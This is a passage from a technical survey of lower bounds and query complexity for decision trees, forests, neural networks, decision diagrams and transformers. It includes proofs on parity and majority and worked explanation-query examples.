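To see why, suppose a leaf's path does not test some variable. The inputs that reach the leaf then form pairs that differ only in that variable, so each pair has one odd and one even input. The leaf therefore adds the same amount to the forest's votes summed over all odd inputs as to its votes summed over all even inputs. If every leaf is like this, the two sums are equal. But a forest that computes parity has a total vote of at least 0 on each odd input and less than 0 on each even input, so the sums cannot be equal.

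The weights play no part in the argument. With a depth limit of 10, no forest can compute the parity of 11 inputs. Forests of one-test trees, which are common in boosting, cannot compute it even for two. (They can get more than half of the inputs right, since the OR of two inputs agrees with their parity in three cases out of four. How closely a limited forest can approximate parity is a separate question.)

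Minsky and Papert proved the corresponding fact about polynomials in 1969. If the sign of a polynomial gives the parity of n inputs, each 0 or 1, the polynomial must contain a product of all n inputs. Basu and colleagues reprove this and show that such a polynomial needs all 2ⁿ possible products, counting the constant. A forest can use fewer terms only because its terms may contain negated variables.

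### How unusual parity is

Parity changes with every single flip of an input, and few practical classification tasks behave like that. Forests cope much better with functions that change less often. Suppose a classifier should output 1 when between 40 and 60 of its 100 inputs are 1. A network needs two hidden gates, "at least 40" and "at least 61", and an output gate that subtracts the second from the first. Boosted trees can test whether

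99 × (number of ones) − 2 × (number of pairs of ones) ≥ 2,400.

With 40 ones, there are 780 pairs and the left side is 2,400. With 39 ones, it is 2,379. The left side is also 2,400 with 60 ones and 2,379 with 61. The forest needs a one-test tree for each input, a two-test tree for each of the 4,950 pairs, and a constant, which add up to 25,051 nodes. This is much larger than the network but still manageable for a computer.

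If the output depends only on the number of ones and switches t times as that number rises from 0 to n, some polynomial of degree t has the right sign on every input. When multiplied out, its terms have at most t variables each, so there are at most about nᵗ of them, which is polynomial in n for any fixed t. Majority switches once and parity n times, which is why voting works for majority but not for parity.

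A network may still compute a parity among other things. As with majority, if fixing some of its inputs makes it compute the parity of k others, every equivalent forest has at least (3/2)ᵏ leaves. This is only 58 leaves for k = 10, but almost 200,000 for k = 30. Basu and colleagues also prove an exponential bound for a related function, which takes n pairs of inputs and is 1 when an odd number of pairs have both inputs equal to 1. A threshold gate over AND gates needs at least 2ⁿ AND gates to compute this function, and Basu and colleagues show that 2ⁿ are enough when n is even.

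### Weighted votes and equal votes

De Colnet and Marquis show that putting weights on the leaves of boosted trees, rather than on whole trees, reduces size by at most a polynomial factor, even though leaf weights look more flexible.

Their example is a tree with leaf values 3, 2, 4 and 3. They split it into three trees of the same shape, one for each distinct value. The tree for the value 3 keeps the two leaves labeled 3 and has 0 on the others. This tree equals 3/2 times the sum of two voting trees, one that votes +1 on the kept leaves and −1 elsewhere, and one that always votes +1. The trees that always vote +1 can be merged into a single leaf with their combined weight.

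A tree whose leaves all have different values needs one copy per leaf, so the total size can grow quadratically. For example, a balanced tree with 64 distinct leaf values has 127 nodes, and its 64 copies have 8,128. Each copy votes +1 on only one leaf, so pruning can shrink it to the path leading there, which has 13 nodes, for a total of 832 nodes plus the constant.

Equal votes are a more serious restriction. The function that separates boosted trees from random forests comes from Goldmann, Hastad and Razborov, in *Majority Gates vs. General Weighted Threshold Gates*. Its inputs, x and y, take the values +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and for a chosen whole number r it depends on whether the sum

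Σ 2ⁱ · yⱼ · (xᵢ,₂ⱼ + xᵢ,₂ⱼ₊₁)

is at least 0, where i runs from 0 to r − 1 and j from 0 to 2r − 1. Each product of a y and an x takes a tree with three tests and four leaves. Boosted trees therefore need 4r² such trees with weights that are powers of two, plus a constant to settle ties. The weights have at most r bits each, so the total size is polynomial.

De Colnet and Marquis show that every random forest for this function has size at least on the order of 2^(r/2)/r^(5/2). This looks exponential, but r is not the number of inputs. The function has 4r² values of x and 2r values of y, so n = 4r² + 2r. In terms of n, the bound is on the order of

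2^(√n/4) / n^(5/4).

This bound outgrows every polynomial, so the separation is valid, but it grows far more slowly than the bound for parity. The difference also appears only for very large inputs. If the unspecified constant is 1, then at r = 64 the function has 16,512 inputs and the bound is 131,072, about the number of nodes in the boosted trees. At r = 100, the function has 40,200 inputs and the bound is about 10¹⁰, while the boosted trees have about 280,000 nodes. So this proof gives little reason to expect a large increase in size from replacing weighted votes with equal ones on a dataset with a few hundred features.

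The proof by Goldmann and colleagues uses a communication argument. Suppose one person knows the values of x, another knows the values of y, and a circuit with one hidden layer and small weights computes the function. The two can pick one hidden gate at random, with heavier gates more likely. The first person sends a short message giving the part of the gate's sum that depends on x, and the second works out the gate's vote.

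The votes on the correct side always outweigh the others, so a randomly chosen vote is right more than half the time, with an advantage of at least 1/(2W), where W is the total weight of the votes. Goldmann and colleagues prove that for this function a short message can give only an advantage exponentially small in r, so W must be exponentially large. A random forest, rewritten as terms with coefficients +1 and −1, can reach such a total only by having exponentially many leaves. Boosted trees can reach it with a few large weights, because a weight of 2ʳ takes only r + 1 bits.

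### Binarized networks and ordinary perceptrons

The parity network needs only weights of +1 and −1, so it is already a binarized network, and the separation from boosted trees holds for binarized networks as well. A general multilayer perceptron may have weights of any size, but De Colnet and Marquis prove that it can be translated into a binarized network in polynomial time.

1. Split each weight into powers of two, such as 13 = 8 + 4 + 1, and add a gate for each part that simply passes the signal on.
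2. Turn each threshold gate into a binary decision diagram that tests the gate's inputs one at a time and keeps track of the sum.
3. Replace each node of the diagram with three threshold gates that have small whole-number weights.
4. Replace each connection of weight w with |w| parallel gates whose connections have weight +1 or −1.
5. Arrange the gates in layers and connect every gate to every gate in the next layer.

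In the last step, a binarized network cannot give an unwanted connection the weight 0, so de Colnet and Marquis duplicate each gate and give the two copies' outgoing connections weights +1 and −1, which cancel. Where a connection should exist, both copies get the same weight and the threshold doubles. Inputs cannot be duplicated like this, so the translation adds a layer after them.

Every step is polynomial, but the result can be extremely deep. For example, a single gate with 100 inputs and 16-bit weights can have 1,600 signals after the first step. The diagram tests them one after another, and each test becomes two layers of gates, so the original gate can turn into a network with as many as 3,200 layers. De Colnet and Marquis warn that the translation may be impractical because of this depth. Although binarized and ordinary networks are equally succinct, someone with an analysis tool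 for binarized networks therefore cannot count on this translation to make the tool usable for ordinary ones.

Goldmann and colleagues prove that, for any fixed d, a polynomial-size circuit of depth d with arbitrary weights has an equivalent of depth d + 1 with small weights and polynomial size. But the exponent of the polynomial grows exponentially with d, which they call an "enormous blowup". They use a probabilistic argument to show that a suitable circuit exists, and add that later work by Goldmann and Karpinski gives an explicit construction whose growth does not depend on the depth.

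### Turning trees into networks

Trees can be translated into networks with little increase in size, because a single threshold gate can compute any term. For a path with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and x₃ = 1, the gate tests whether x₁ − x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2. Only inputs that follow the whole path reach 2. A forest can therefore be translated into a network with one hidden gate per leaf and an output gate that sums the leaves' weighted votes. A boosted ensemble of 500 trees with 32 leaves each becomes a network with 16,000 hidden gates in one layer.

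Numeric inputs need one more layer, which tests conditions such as "income above 40,000" before the leaf gates combine the results. Kumano and Akutsu show that every random forest with n nodes has an equivalent network of depth 3 with a number of nodes proportional to n. Earlier researchers had proved this for neurons with a step or smooth S-shaped response. Kumano and Akutsu extend it to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common kind of neuron that outputs its weighted sum if positive and 0 otherwise.

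These networks reproduce the forest's decisions. Kumar (2026) shows in *A Gap Between Decision Trees and Neural Networks* that, for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, reproducing a tree's output as a number can be much harder than reproducing its decisions. Such a network computes a score, which a threshold turns into a decision. Kumar measures the score's complexity by its Radon total variation, which corresponds to the smallest total weight that a network of unlimited width needs to represent the score.

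Suppose a tree has a single input x and outputs 1 when x is at least 5 and 0 otherwise. A ramp that rises from 0 to 1 over a width of 0.1 has a complexity of 20, and one with a width of 0.01 has a complexity of 200. The tree's output jumps from 0 to 1, so its complexity is infinite. But the straight line x − 4 has a complexity of only 2, and thresholding it at 1 gives the same decision as the tree for every x, because the line reaches 1 exactly at x = 5.

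Kumar proves that the same contrast holds with any number of inputs. A tree that outputs 1 inside a box and 0 outside it has infinite complexity, yet a smooth score of finite complexity, cut off at 1, recovers the box exactly. If the tree tests more than one input, softening its individual tests usually leaves the complexity infinite. Blurring the whole function makes the complexity finite, but Kumar's bound then grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

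So the translation into a small network works for decisions, but it may not work if a shallow network's score must stay close to the tree's output of 0 or 1. With Boolean inputs this problem does not arise, because no input lies close to the boundary of a test. For the path above, one ReLU neuron applied to x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1 outputs exactly 1 on the inputs that reach the leaf and 0 on all others.

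## Proofs about which questions become easy, and about other target languages

The smallest tree equivalent to a network can be exponentially larger than the network, but a computer can answer many explanation queries about a tree in one pass over its nodes. For forests and networks the same queries are NP-hard, so a fast algorithm for any of them would also lead to fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, and nobody has found one for any of those. Some other languages also make these queries easy and can represent the same functions far more compactly than trees, but a general theorem limits how compact any such language can be.

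### Running the queries on a small tree

*On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a classifier that recognizes common hollyhocks by four features: deciduous foliage (x₁), heart-shaped leaves (x₂), large flowers (x₃) and a light green stem (x₄). This tree computes it with nine nodes.

```
x₁ = 0 .................... output 0
x₁ = 1
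├── x₂ = 1 ................ output 1
└── x₂ = 0
    ├── x₃ = 0 ............ output 0
    └── x₃ = 1
        ├── x₄ = 0 ........ output 0
        └── x₄ = 1 ........ output 1
```

A plant with all four features gets output 1. One query is to find the smallest change to the input that would alter this output. For each leaf with output 0, an algorithm counts how many of the plant's features would have to change to reach that leaf. The leaf at x₁ = 0 requires one change and the other two require two each, so the smallest change is to the foliage.

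Another query counts the inputs with a given output. A leaf reached after d tests receives 2^(4−d) of the 16 possible inputs. The two leaves with output 1 are reached after two and four tests, so they receive 4 + 1 = 5 inputs, and the other 11 inputs get output 0. A count far from what the user expected may point to a problem with the training data.

A sufficient reason is a set of the input's variables whose values guarantee the output, whatever values the other variables take. To check whether x₁ and x₂ form one for this plant, an algorithm follows only the branches that agree with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1. These branches lead to a single leaf with output 1, so x₁ and x₂ form a sufficient reason.

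To find a sufficient reason, the algorithm can start with all four variables and try to drop them one at a time, repeating the check after each attempt. If it tries x₄ and x₃ first, it can drop both, which leaves x₁ and x₂. If it tries x₂ first, it can drop x₂, because a plant with the other three features is a hollyhock either way. It can then drop nothing else, which leaves x₁, x₃ and x₄. No variable can be dropped from either set, but the first set is smaller. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is a much harder problem.

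### Which queries are hard for which models

Audemard and colleagues study nine queries. Three concern a single input. These include finding the smallest change that alters the output and finding a sufficient reason from which no variable can be removed. The other six concern the whole classifier. These include counting the inputs with a given output, checking whether a feature is irrelevant (as a protected attribute ought to be), and checking whether a feature affects the output in only one direction, so that a higher income never turns an approved loan into a refusal. The answer to some queries is a list that may be exponentially long. Such a query is "easy" if the time between consecutive items is polynomial.

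All nine queries are easy for decision trees but NP-hard for random forests, boosted trees, multilayer perceptrons, binarized networks, DNF formulas and decision lists. A decision list is a series of if-then rules tried in order, and the hollyhock classifier can be written as a list of only four rules. Few people would find that list harder to read than the tree. NP-hardness therefore concerns what algorithms can do as models grow, and is a poor guide to what people can read.

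In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues classify the complexity of four queries more precisely for trees, single threshold gates and ReLU networks. Bassan and colleagues extended the classification to forests in 2025 and found that the queries fall in the same complexity classes for forests as for networks.

| Query | Single tree | Single threshold gate | Forest or network |
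|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count inputs with a given output | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An NP-complete query is as hard as satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some input makes a given CNF formula 1. A positive answer to such a query is easy to verify by running the network on the changed input and checking that the output differs. With a coNP-complete query, only a negative answer is easy to verify. A single counterexample refutes a supposed sufficient reason, but nobody knows a comparably short way to confirm that a reason is sufficient. Most researchers expect Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems to stay hard even for a computer that could solve satisfiability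 instantly, and #P-complete counting problems to be harder still.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is the only query in the table that is hard for a single tree. This does not contradict Audemard and colleagues, whose nine queries require only a sufficient reason from which no variable can be removed. Their list also includes a "minimum-cardinality explanation", which differs from the smallest sufficient reason because it counts only the features that are present. For example, a plant with every feature except deciduous foliage gets output 0, and so does a plant with no features. The minimum-cardinality explanation for the first plant is therefore empty, while its smallest sufficient reason is x₁ = 0.

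For a single threshold gate, the smallest sufficient reason is easy to find because one can rank the variables by how much each contributes to the output and take the largest contributors first. Counting is hard because it amounts to counting the solutions of a knapsack problem, in which items of different weights must fit under a limit. Barceló and colleagues show that counting takes polynomial time if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast algorithm can closely approximate the count for any weights. Under standard assumptions, neither result holds for networks with hidden layers.

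The same paper compares shallow networks with deep ones, using a finer scale on which NP-complete problems can differ in difficulty. If the levels of that scale are distinct, as specialists assume, finding the smallest change is strictly harder for networks of 36 layers than for networks of 6, provided that the weights are short. Barceló and colleagues present this as a formal notion that happens to match some common beliefs about which models are interpretable, not as a definition of interpretability. They also note that the ranking depends on the choice of query. In the table, trees do better on one query and threshold gates on another.

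### How a formula becomes a forest or a network

The hardness proofs convert an arbitrary CNF formula into a forest or network of about the same size. The following formula has three clauses.

(x₁ OR x₂) AND (NOT x₁ OR x₃) AND (NOT x₂ OR NOT x₃)

Audemard and colleagues start the forest with one tree per clause. Each tree tests its clause's variables in turn, votes +1 as soon as one satisfies the clause, and votes −1 if none does. They then add trees that always vote −1, one fewer than there are clauses. The three clauses here give three clause trees and two constant ones. If all three clauses hold, the votes sum to 3 − 2 = 1 and the forest outputs 1. If one fails, they sum to 2 − 1 − 2 = −1 and it outputs 0.

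The network has one hidden gate per clause. For this formula, the hidden gates test whether x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, whether −x₁ + x₃ ≥ 0, and whether −x₂ − x₃ ≥ −1. The output gate tests whether all three hidden gates output 1.

An algorithm that finds the smallest change to an input that alters a CNF formula's output, or reports that none exists, can be used to decide satisfiability. Given any CNF formula, the reduction adds one unused variable and a clause that rules out setting every variable to 1, so the input of all ones gets output 0. If the original formula has a solution, that solution with the new variable set to 0 gets output 1, so some change alters the output. If it has no solution, the output is 0 everywhere and no change alters it. The same construction works for sufficient reasons, because fixing no variables guarantees output 0 exactly when the original formula has no solution.

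The construction also shows that the queries stay hard when every tree in the forest is small, because satisfiability is NP-complete even when each clause has only three variables, and such a clause becomes a tree with three tests. Limiting the number of trees does help, since a fixed number of them can be merged into one tree of polynomial size. Bassan and colleagues find that the same limit does not help with linear models, where an ensemble of only two is already hard for every query they study. One explanation is that two threshold gates can require a weighted sum to be at least t and at most t, and so exactly t. Deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to exactly t is NP-complete.

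Bassan and colleagues also cover Shapley values, a common way to divide a prediction among the features by their average contribution. If the features are independent, these values are easy to compute for a single tree but #P-hard for a forest. Ensembles of networks have no such gap, because the queries are already hard for one network.

These are worst-case results, and trained forests are often easier. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* reports that a solver-based method for finding sufficient reasons is quite efficient in practice. It also proposes a substitute that is easier to compute, the "majoritary reason", which is a set of values that forces more than half of the trees to vote for the output. A greedy algorithm finds one in time proportional to the number of variables times the size of the forest. A majoritary reason always guarantees the forest's output,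 but it may include irrelevant variables. In an example with three trees, two variables are enough to guarantee the output for one input, while every majoritary reason has three. The difference can be arbitrarily large, but in experiments on standard datasets, majoritary reasons were slightly shorter than the sufficient reasons the solver found.

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (Takemura, Otani and Inoue, 2026) tested another solver-based method on 20 datasets. The method did well at listing all the majoritary reasons for a prediction but had trouble with large forests. Solvers can therefore answer some of these queries without translating the model into a tree, but with no guarantee about how long they will take.

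A polynomial-time guarantee for trees can also be of little use, because the time is polynomial in the size of the tree. The tree for parity has a leaf for every input, so reading through it is no faster than running the network on all 2ⁿ inputs. A better target language would keep these queries easy without repeating subtrees.

### Decision diagrams and their relatives

Decision diagrams avoid much of this repetition because their branches can rejoin. To compute parity, a diagram only has to track whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. It needs one node for the first variable, two for each later variable and two for the outputs, for a total of 2n + 1. For 20 inputs, that is 41 nodes, compared with 2,097,151 for the tree.

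Barceló and colleagues prove their polynomial-time results for free binary decision diagrams (FBDDs), in which no path tests a variable twice. Trees are a special case, so the same algorithms work for both. To count the inputs with output 1, an algorithm gives the outputs their own values, 0 and 1, then works upwards and gives each node the average of its two successors' values. The value at the top is the share of inputs with output 1. The algorithm visits each node once, however many paths run through it. In the parity diagram, every test node gets the value ½, so half of all inputs have an odd number of 1s.

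Majority also has a small diagram, as shown earlier, so the two functions that require exponentially large trees or forests are not evidence against using diagrams as a target.

Darwiche and Marquis rank FBDDs among several circuit languages. Decomposable negation normal form (DNNF) is the most general, and each later row of the table adds a restriction.

| Language | Added restriction | Questions that become easy |
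|---|---|---|
| DNNF | branches of an AND share no variables | Does any input get output 1? Do given values guarantee output 0? |
| d-DNNF | branches of an OR are never 1 together | Do given values guarantee output 1? How many inputs get output 1? |
| FBDD | every OR is a test of one variable | none beyond those above |
| OBDD | all paths test the variables in the same order | Are two diagrams equivalent? |

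The "d" stands for deterministic and the "O" for ordered. Each language in the table is strictly more succinct than the next. For DNNF and d-DNNF, the 2002 proof depends on the standard but unproved assumption that the polynomial hierarchy, a ladder of complexity classes starting with P and NP, does not collapse.

If the branches of an AND share no variables, an algorithm can look for a solution to each branch separately and combine the solutions. It can also count the solutions of each branch and multiply the counts. At an OR, it can add the counts only if no solution belongs to two branches, which is why counting requires determinism.

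If a loan classifier is a DNNF circuit that outputs 1 for "approve", it is easy to confirm that certain facts about an applicant guarantee a refusal, but confirming that they guarantee an approval is hard unless P = NP. A second DNNF circuit for the opposite function would make approvals easy to confirm too, but it would have to be compiled separately because DNNF has no polynomial-time procedure for negation.

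DNNF and forests are incomparable on de Colnet and Marquis's map, as two examples show. Parity's diagram is also a DNNF circuit of linear size, but its forests grow exponentially. Conversely, every CNF formula has an equivalent forest of linear size, but Darwiche and Marquis show that some have no equivalent DNNF of polynomial size unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

A query can be easy to compute and still have a long answer. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes the "complete reason" for a decision, which is the most general condition that guarantees the decision and is built only from the input's own values, using AND and OR. For the hollyhock with all four features, it is x₁ AND (x₂ OR (x₃ AND x₄)), which combines the two sufficient reasons found earlier. An algorithm can compute the complete reason from an OBDD in linear time. But if the function is the majority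 of 101 variables and the input is all ones, any 51 variables form a sufficient reason, so the complete reason combines about 2 × 10²⁹ of them. Darwiche acknowledges that complete reasons can be too complex for people to interpret.

Darwiche and Marquis accept DNNF as a target language without expecting anyone to read it, and they exclude the more readable CNF because the basic queries on it are hard. A diagram with 2,603 nodes, such as the one for the majority of 101 variables, may work well for a verification program but be useless to a person as an explanation.

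### An obstacle for every target

The lower bounds for trees and forests each concern one language. Darwiche and Marquis cite a more general classical result about clausal entailment, due to Selman and Kautz and to Cadoli and Donini. For a classifier, clausal entailment is the question of whether fixing certain variables guarantees output 0. In any target language that makes this question easy to answer, some CNF formulas have no equivalent of polynomial size, unless NP is contained in P/poly.

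P/poly is the class of problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve when given some extra information, called advice. The advice must be polynomial in length and the same for all inputs of a given length. If NP were contained in P/poly, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level, which specialists consider very unlikely.

The usual argument encodes all formulas on n variables in a single formula. There are 8 · C(n, 3) possible clauses with three different variables, or 1,293,600 for n = 100. Each clause gets its own switch variable s and becomes "NOT s OR clause", and AND joins the results. A clause then has an effect exactly when its switch is 1.

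To test whether a particular formula has a solution, one can now turn on exactly its clauses and check whether this guarantees output 0. If it does, the formula has no solution. An equivalent of polynomial size in a language with fast clausal entailment would therefore provide a fast test of satisfiability for every formula on n variables. The compilation time does not matter, because one compilation serves all of these formulas.

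The packed formula is a CNF, so a network with one hidden layer can compute it using one hidden gate per clause, and a forest of similar size can compute it too. So no target language with this easy query can represent every network, or every forest, in polynomial size. Unlike the bounds for majority and parity, this conclusion depends on an unproved assumption, but it also covers languages not yet invented. It doesn't determine whether a particular trained network has a small diagram, which has to be measured.

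### Circuits and programs

The obstacle does not apply to a target language in which the query is not easy. Each threshold gate only adds numbers and compares the sum with a constant, and a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates can do both in polynomial size. Barceló and colleagues prove that such circuits can also be translated into ReLU networks. A NOT gate becomes a neuron that computes 1 − x. An AND gate with m inputs becomes a neuron that adds its inputs and subtracts m − 1, so it outputs 1 if all the inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise.

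A program is even easier to produce, since a short loop that multiplies, adds and compares is equivalent to the network when combined with the list of weights. For parity, one line that counts the ones and returns the remainder after division by two is enough.

Every CNF formula is a circuit and can be written as a program, so queries that are hard for CNF remain hard for circuits and programs. These hardness results apply to algorithms that must handle every program, so it may still be possible to prove facts about a particular one. For example, the one-line program for parity makes it obvious that changing any single input changes the output. A program is verifiable when it has structure that a proof can use. Translating a network directly into a loop over a million trained weights adds no such structure, so the resulting program is no easier to reason about than the network.

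Circuits can also serve as an intermediate step. In *On Tractable XAI Queries based on Compiled Representations*, Audemard, Koriche and Marquis (2020) first turn a classifier into a circuit with the same behaviour, then compile the circuit into a language in which queries are easy to answer. The first step is simple for forests, because the circuit just records each tree's vote for each class and counts the votes. The general obstacle applies to the second step.

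Their example is a forest of three trees that labels fruit as grape, banana or apple according to whether it is sweet, green and round. The forest is equivalent to three short rules: a fruit is a grape if it is neither sweet nor green, a banana if it is not round, and an apple if it is round and either sweet or green but not both. A fruit with none of the three properties is therefore labelled both grape and banana, and a fruit with all three gets no label. In any language that makes it easy to fix variables and count inputs, an algorithm can count such ambiguous or unlabelled cases in polynomial time.

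### Transformers and automata

The trade-off between small size and easy queries also applies to models that read sequences of any length. A finite automaton reads one symbol at a time and keeps only its current state, much like a decision diagram that may contain loops. An algorithm can check whether the automaton accepts at least one sequence by searching through its states once.

Bergsträßer and colleagues compare automata with an idealized transformer in which each attention step selects exactly one position. They show that a transformer of size polynomial in N can check that a sequence consists of blocks that start with N-bit addresses in increasing order. With N = 4, the addresses run from 0000 to 1111, which gives 16 blocks. In general, the 2^N blocks can together record the memory of a computation with 2^N cells. Such a computation can count to about 2^(2^N) before it stops, so there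 is a small transformer that accepts only sequences of at least roughly that length.

An automaton for the same task must have more states than the shortest accepted sequence has symbols. Otherwise it would visit some state twice while reading that sequence, and cutting out the symbols between the two visits would leave a shorter accepted sequence. The number of states is therefore doubly exponential in N. For N = 10, the number 2^(2^N) has 309 digits.

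The bound for recurrent networks follows from the one for automata. A recurrent network that stores D numbers of k bits each has at most 2^(kD) states, so kD must be exponential in N. Formulas of linear temporal logic, a standard language for specifying how systems behave over time, must also be exponentially large. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that these sizes are the worst case, since every transformer of this kind with fixed precision has an equivalent formula of at most exponential size and an equivalent automaton of at most doubly exponential size.

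The drawback is again that queries are hard to answer. Deciding whether one of these transformers accepts any sequence is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory. This rules out a polynomial-time algorithm, even without assuming that P and NP differ. The proof relies on sequences of unlimited length, but a deployed model reads only up to a fixed limit. The result therefore describes how the difficulty grows, not how hard any particular model is to analyse. Checking whether two such transformers are equivalent is also EXPSPACE-complete, so someone who found an exact, simpler replacement for a transformer might have no practical way to confirm that it is exact.

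## Proofs for trees and forests that may make errors

The bounds for exact trees and forests don't apply if the student may disagree with the network on even one input. Distilled trees usually disagree on many, so the practical question is how large a tree must be to agree with the network on, say, 95% of inputs.

Most proofs about trees and forests that may make errors assume that all 2ⁿ inputs are equally likely, and this section does too until it introduces another distribution. *Lower Bounds for Approximate Knowledge Compilation* (de Colnet and Mengel, 2020) points out that a single leaf with the teacher's more common output already agrees with the teacher on at least half of the inputs, so only fidelity above 50% is meaningful.

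### Parity and a single tree

A leaf whose path leaves out some variable receives as many odd inputs as even ones, so it agrees with parity on exactly half of its inputs, whatever it outputs. Only a leaf at depth n can do better, because it receives a single input. If a tree has L leaves at depth n, its fidelity is therefore at most

1/2 + L/2^(n+1).

For 20 variables and 1,000 such leaves, this is 50.05%. A fidelity of 90% takes at least 838,861 leaves, only about a fifth fewer than the 1,048,576 in the exact tree.

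### Parity and forests of shallow trees

A forest of trees with depth below n can't compute parity exactly, but it can be much more accurate than a single tree of that depth, whose accuracy never exceeds 50%.

Each leaf's term is a product of factors xᵢ or 1 − xᵢ. If no tree is deeper than k, the forest's total vote is therefore a polynomial of degree at most k, and the forest outputs 1 when the polynomial is at least 0. Razborov and Viola (2012), in *Real Advantage*, credit Aspnes, Beigel, Furst and Rudich with the result that a higher degree always allows such a polynomial to agree with parity more often. The number of inputs on which the forest is wrong is at least

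C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d), where d = ⌊(n − k − 1)/2⌋.

To prove this, suppose that a forest is wrong on fewer inputs, and call its total vote V. (Adding a tiny constant to V removes any ties at 0.)

1. A polynomial of degree d in n Boolean variables has C(n, 0) + … + C(n, d) coefficients. Requiring it to be 0 on each wrong input gives fewer equations than coefficients, so some nonzero polynomial q meets all the requirements.
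2. The product q²V has degree at most k + 2d, which is less than n. Each of its terms leaves out some variable, so it adds up to the same amount over the odd inputs as over the even ones.
3. On the wrong inputs, q²V is 0. On the others, V is positive if the input is odd and negative if it is even. The sum over the odd inputs is therefore at least 0, the sum over the even ones is at most 0, and at least one of them is not 0. The two sums cannot be equal, which is a contradiction.

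When n − k is odd, the bound is exact, because a polynomial in the number of ones that changes sign k times around n/2 achieves it.

| Depth of the trees | Best fidelity to parity, 20 inputs | Best fidelity to parity, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.8% | 54.0% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 61.8% |
| 5 | 86.8% | 69.1% |
| 9 | 97.9% | 81.6% |
| 13 | 99.9% | 90.3% |

These figures allow any number of trees and any weights. The construction that reaches them uses one tree for every product of up to k variables, which means 21,700 trees for 20 inputs at depth 5 and about 8 × 10¹⁵ for 100 inputs at depth 13. Razborov and Viola note that a degree proportional to √n is enough to match any function of the number of ones on nearly all inputs, because that number is rarely more than a few multiples of √n away from n/2.

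The bound on depth also gives a bound on size. A leaf deeper than k receives at most a fraction 1/2^(k+1) of the inputs. If a forest has s leaves, deleting those deeper than k therefore changes its output on at most a fraction s/2^(k+1) of the inputs. The remaining forest is a polynomial of degree k, so the original forest's fidelity is at most the best fidelity for depth k plus s/2^(k+1).

With the most favorable k, 90% fidelity requires about 150 leaves for 100 inputs, about 420,000 for 400, and more than 10³⁵ for 10,000. The minimum grows like 2 to a multiple of √n, which is faster than any polynomial. So the separation between networks and forests still holds at a fixed error rate, although this bound is far weaker than the (3/2)ⁿ bound for exact forests.

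Parity is an extreme case even among functions without any structure. *Almost every Boolean function has central threshold degree* (Anthony, 2026) proves that for almost every function of n inputs, the lowest-degree polynomial that represents it exactly has degree n/2, rounded up or down. A forest for a typical function therefore needs some trees about half as deep as parity's. Much less is known about approximation. Razborov and Viola describe it as an open problem to find a specific function on which the accuracy of every polynomial of degree log₂ n differs from 50% by much less than 1/√n.

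### Majority and a single tree

Majority is a fairer test of distillation because it is close to what a linear classifier computes. Trees for majority must also be exponentially large, even if they are allowed to make errors. The proof uses an inequality from O'Donnell and Servedio's *Learning Monotone Decision Trees in Polynomial Time*.

Inputs and outputs here are +1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, and S is the sum of the n inputs. A tree's correlation with S is the average of its output times S. Majority's output always has the same sign as S, so its correlation is the average of |S|, which is the largest possible. This is about 8.04 for 101 inputs and about √(2n/π) in general.

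A tree with few leaves can't reach this value. At each leaf, the untested variables average to 0, so only the tested ones contribute. Let R be the sum of the tested variables' values on the path to the leaf. The tree's correlation is at most the average of |R|, which is at most the square root of the average of R².

Expanding R² gives 1 for each tested variable, plus products of two different variables, and these products average to 0 over all the leaves. The average of R² is therefore the average number of tests. This equals the entropy of the leaf that a random input reaches, which is at most log₂ s for a tree with s leaves. So the correlation is at most √(log₂ s).

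Errors reduce the correlation that a tree needs. Being wrong on an input costs 2|S| times the probability of that input. If the error rate is e, the total cost is at most 2√(en), by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality and the fact that S² averages n. The tree must therefore satisfy

√(log₂ s) ≥ (average of |S|) − 2√(en).

A sharper version adds up the actual effect of the errors when they fall on the most lopsided inputs, where each error has the largest effect. For 101 inputs, the two versions give the following minimums.

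| Error rate | Leaves, simple bound | Leaves, sharper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | about 3 × 10¹⁹ | about 3 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1% | about 9 × 10¹⁰ | about 6 × 10¹⁶ |
| 5% | about 6,000 | about 6 × 10⁹ |
| 10% | about 7 | about 39,000 |

At zero error the argument gives a lower bound of 3 × 10¹⁹ leaves, but the smallest exact tree has 4 × 10²⁹, so the inequality is very loose and the true minimums are probably much higher than the bounds. A real tree would also make most of its errors on close votes, where they matter little. The sharper bound still grows exponentially with n for any fixed error rate below about 24%, so a single neuron can compute a function that no tree of polynomial size approximates well.

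The obvious approximations are correspondingly poor. A tree that takes the majority of nine of the 101 variables has 252 leaves and a fidelity of about 60%. Using 21 variables raises the fidelity to only about 65%, but the tree then has 705,432 leaves.

The proof also shows that any tree for the majority of 101 inputs with a 5% error rate makes at least 32 tests on average. The same bound holds for a decision diagram that tests no variable twice, because unfolding it into a tree doesn't change its paths. So letting branches rejoin makes the model smaller but doesn't shorten the explanation of a single prediction.

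Allowing errors shrinks diagrams more than it shrinks trees. De Colnet and Mengel cite a result by Gopalan and colleagues that every function computed by a single threshold gate has an approximate ordered diagram of size polynomial in n and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. Some of these functions need exponentially large ordered diagrams if no errors are allowed.

O'Donnell and Servedio's inequality also applies to trained networks. For any Boolean teacher, one can use random inputs to estimate the correlation between its output and each input variable, then add up the absolute values. If the total A exceeds 2√(en), every tree with error rate e has at least 2^((A − 2√(en))²) leaves. The test can rule out a small tree but cannot show that one exists. Parity has zero correlation with every input variable, so A is 0 and the test gives no information.

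### When a small approximate tree exists

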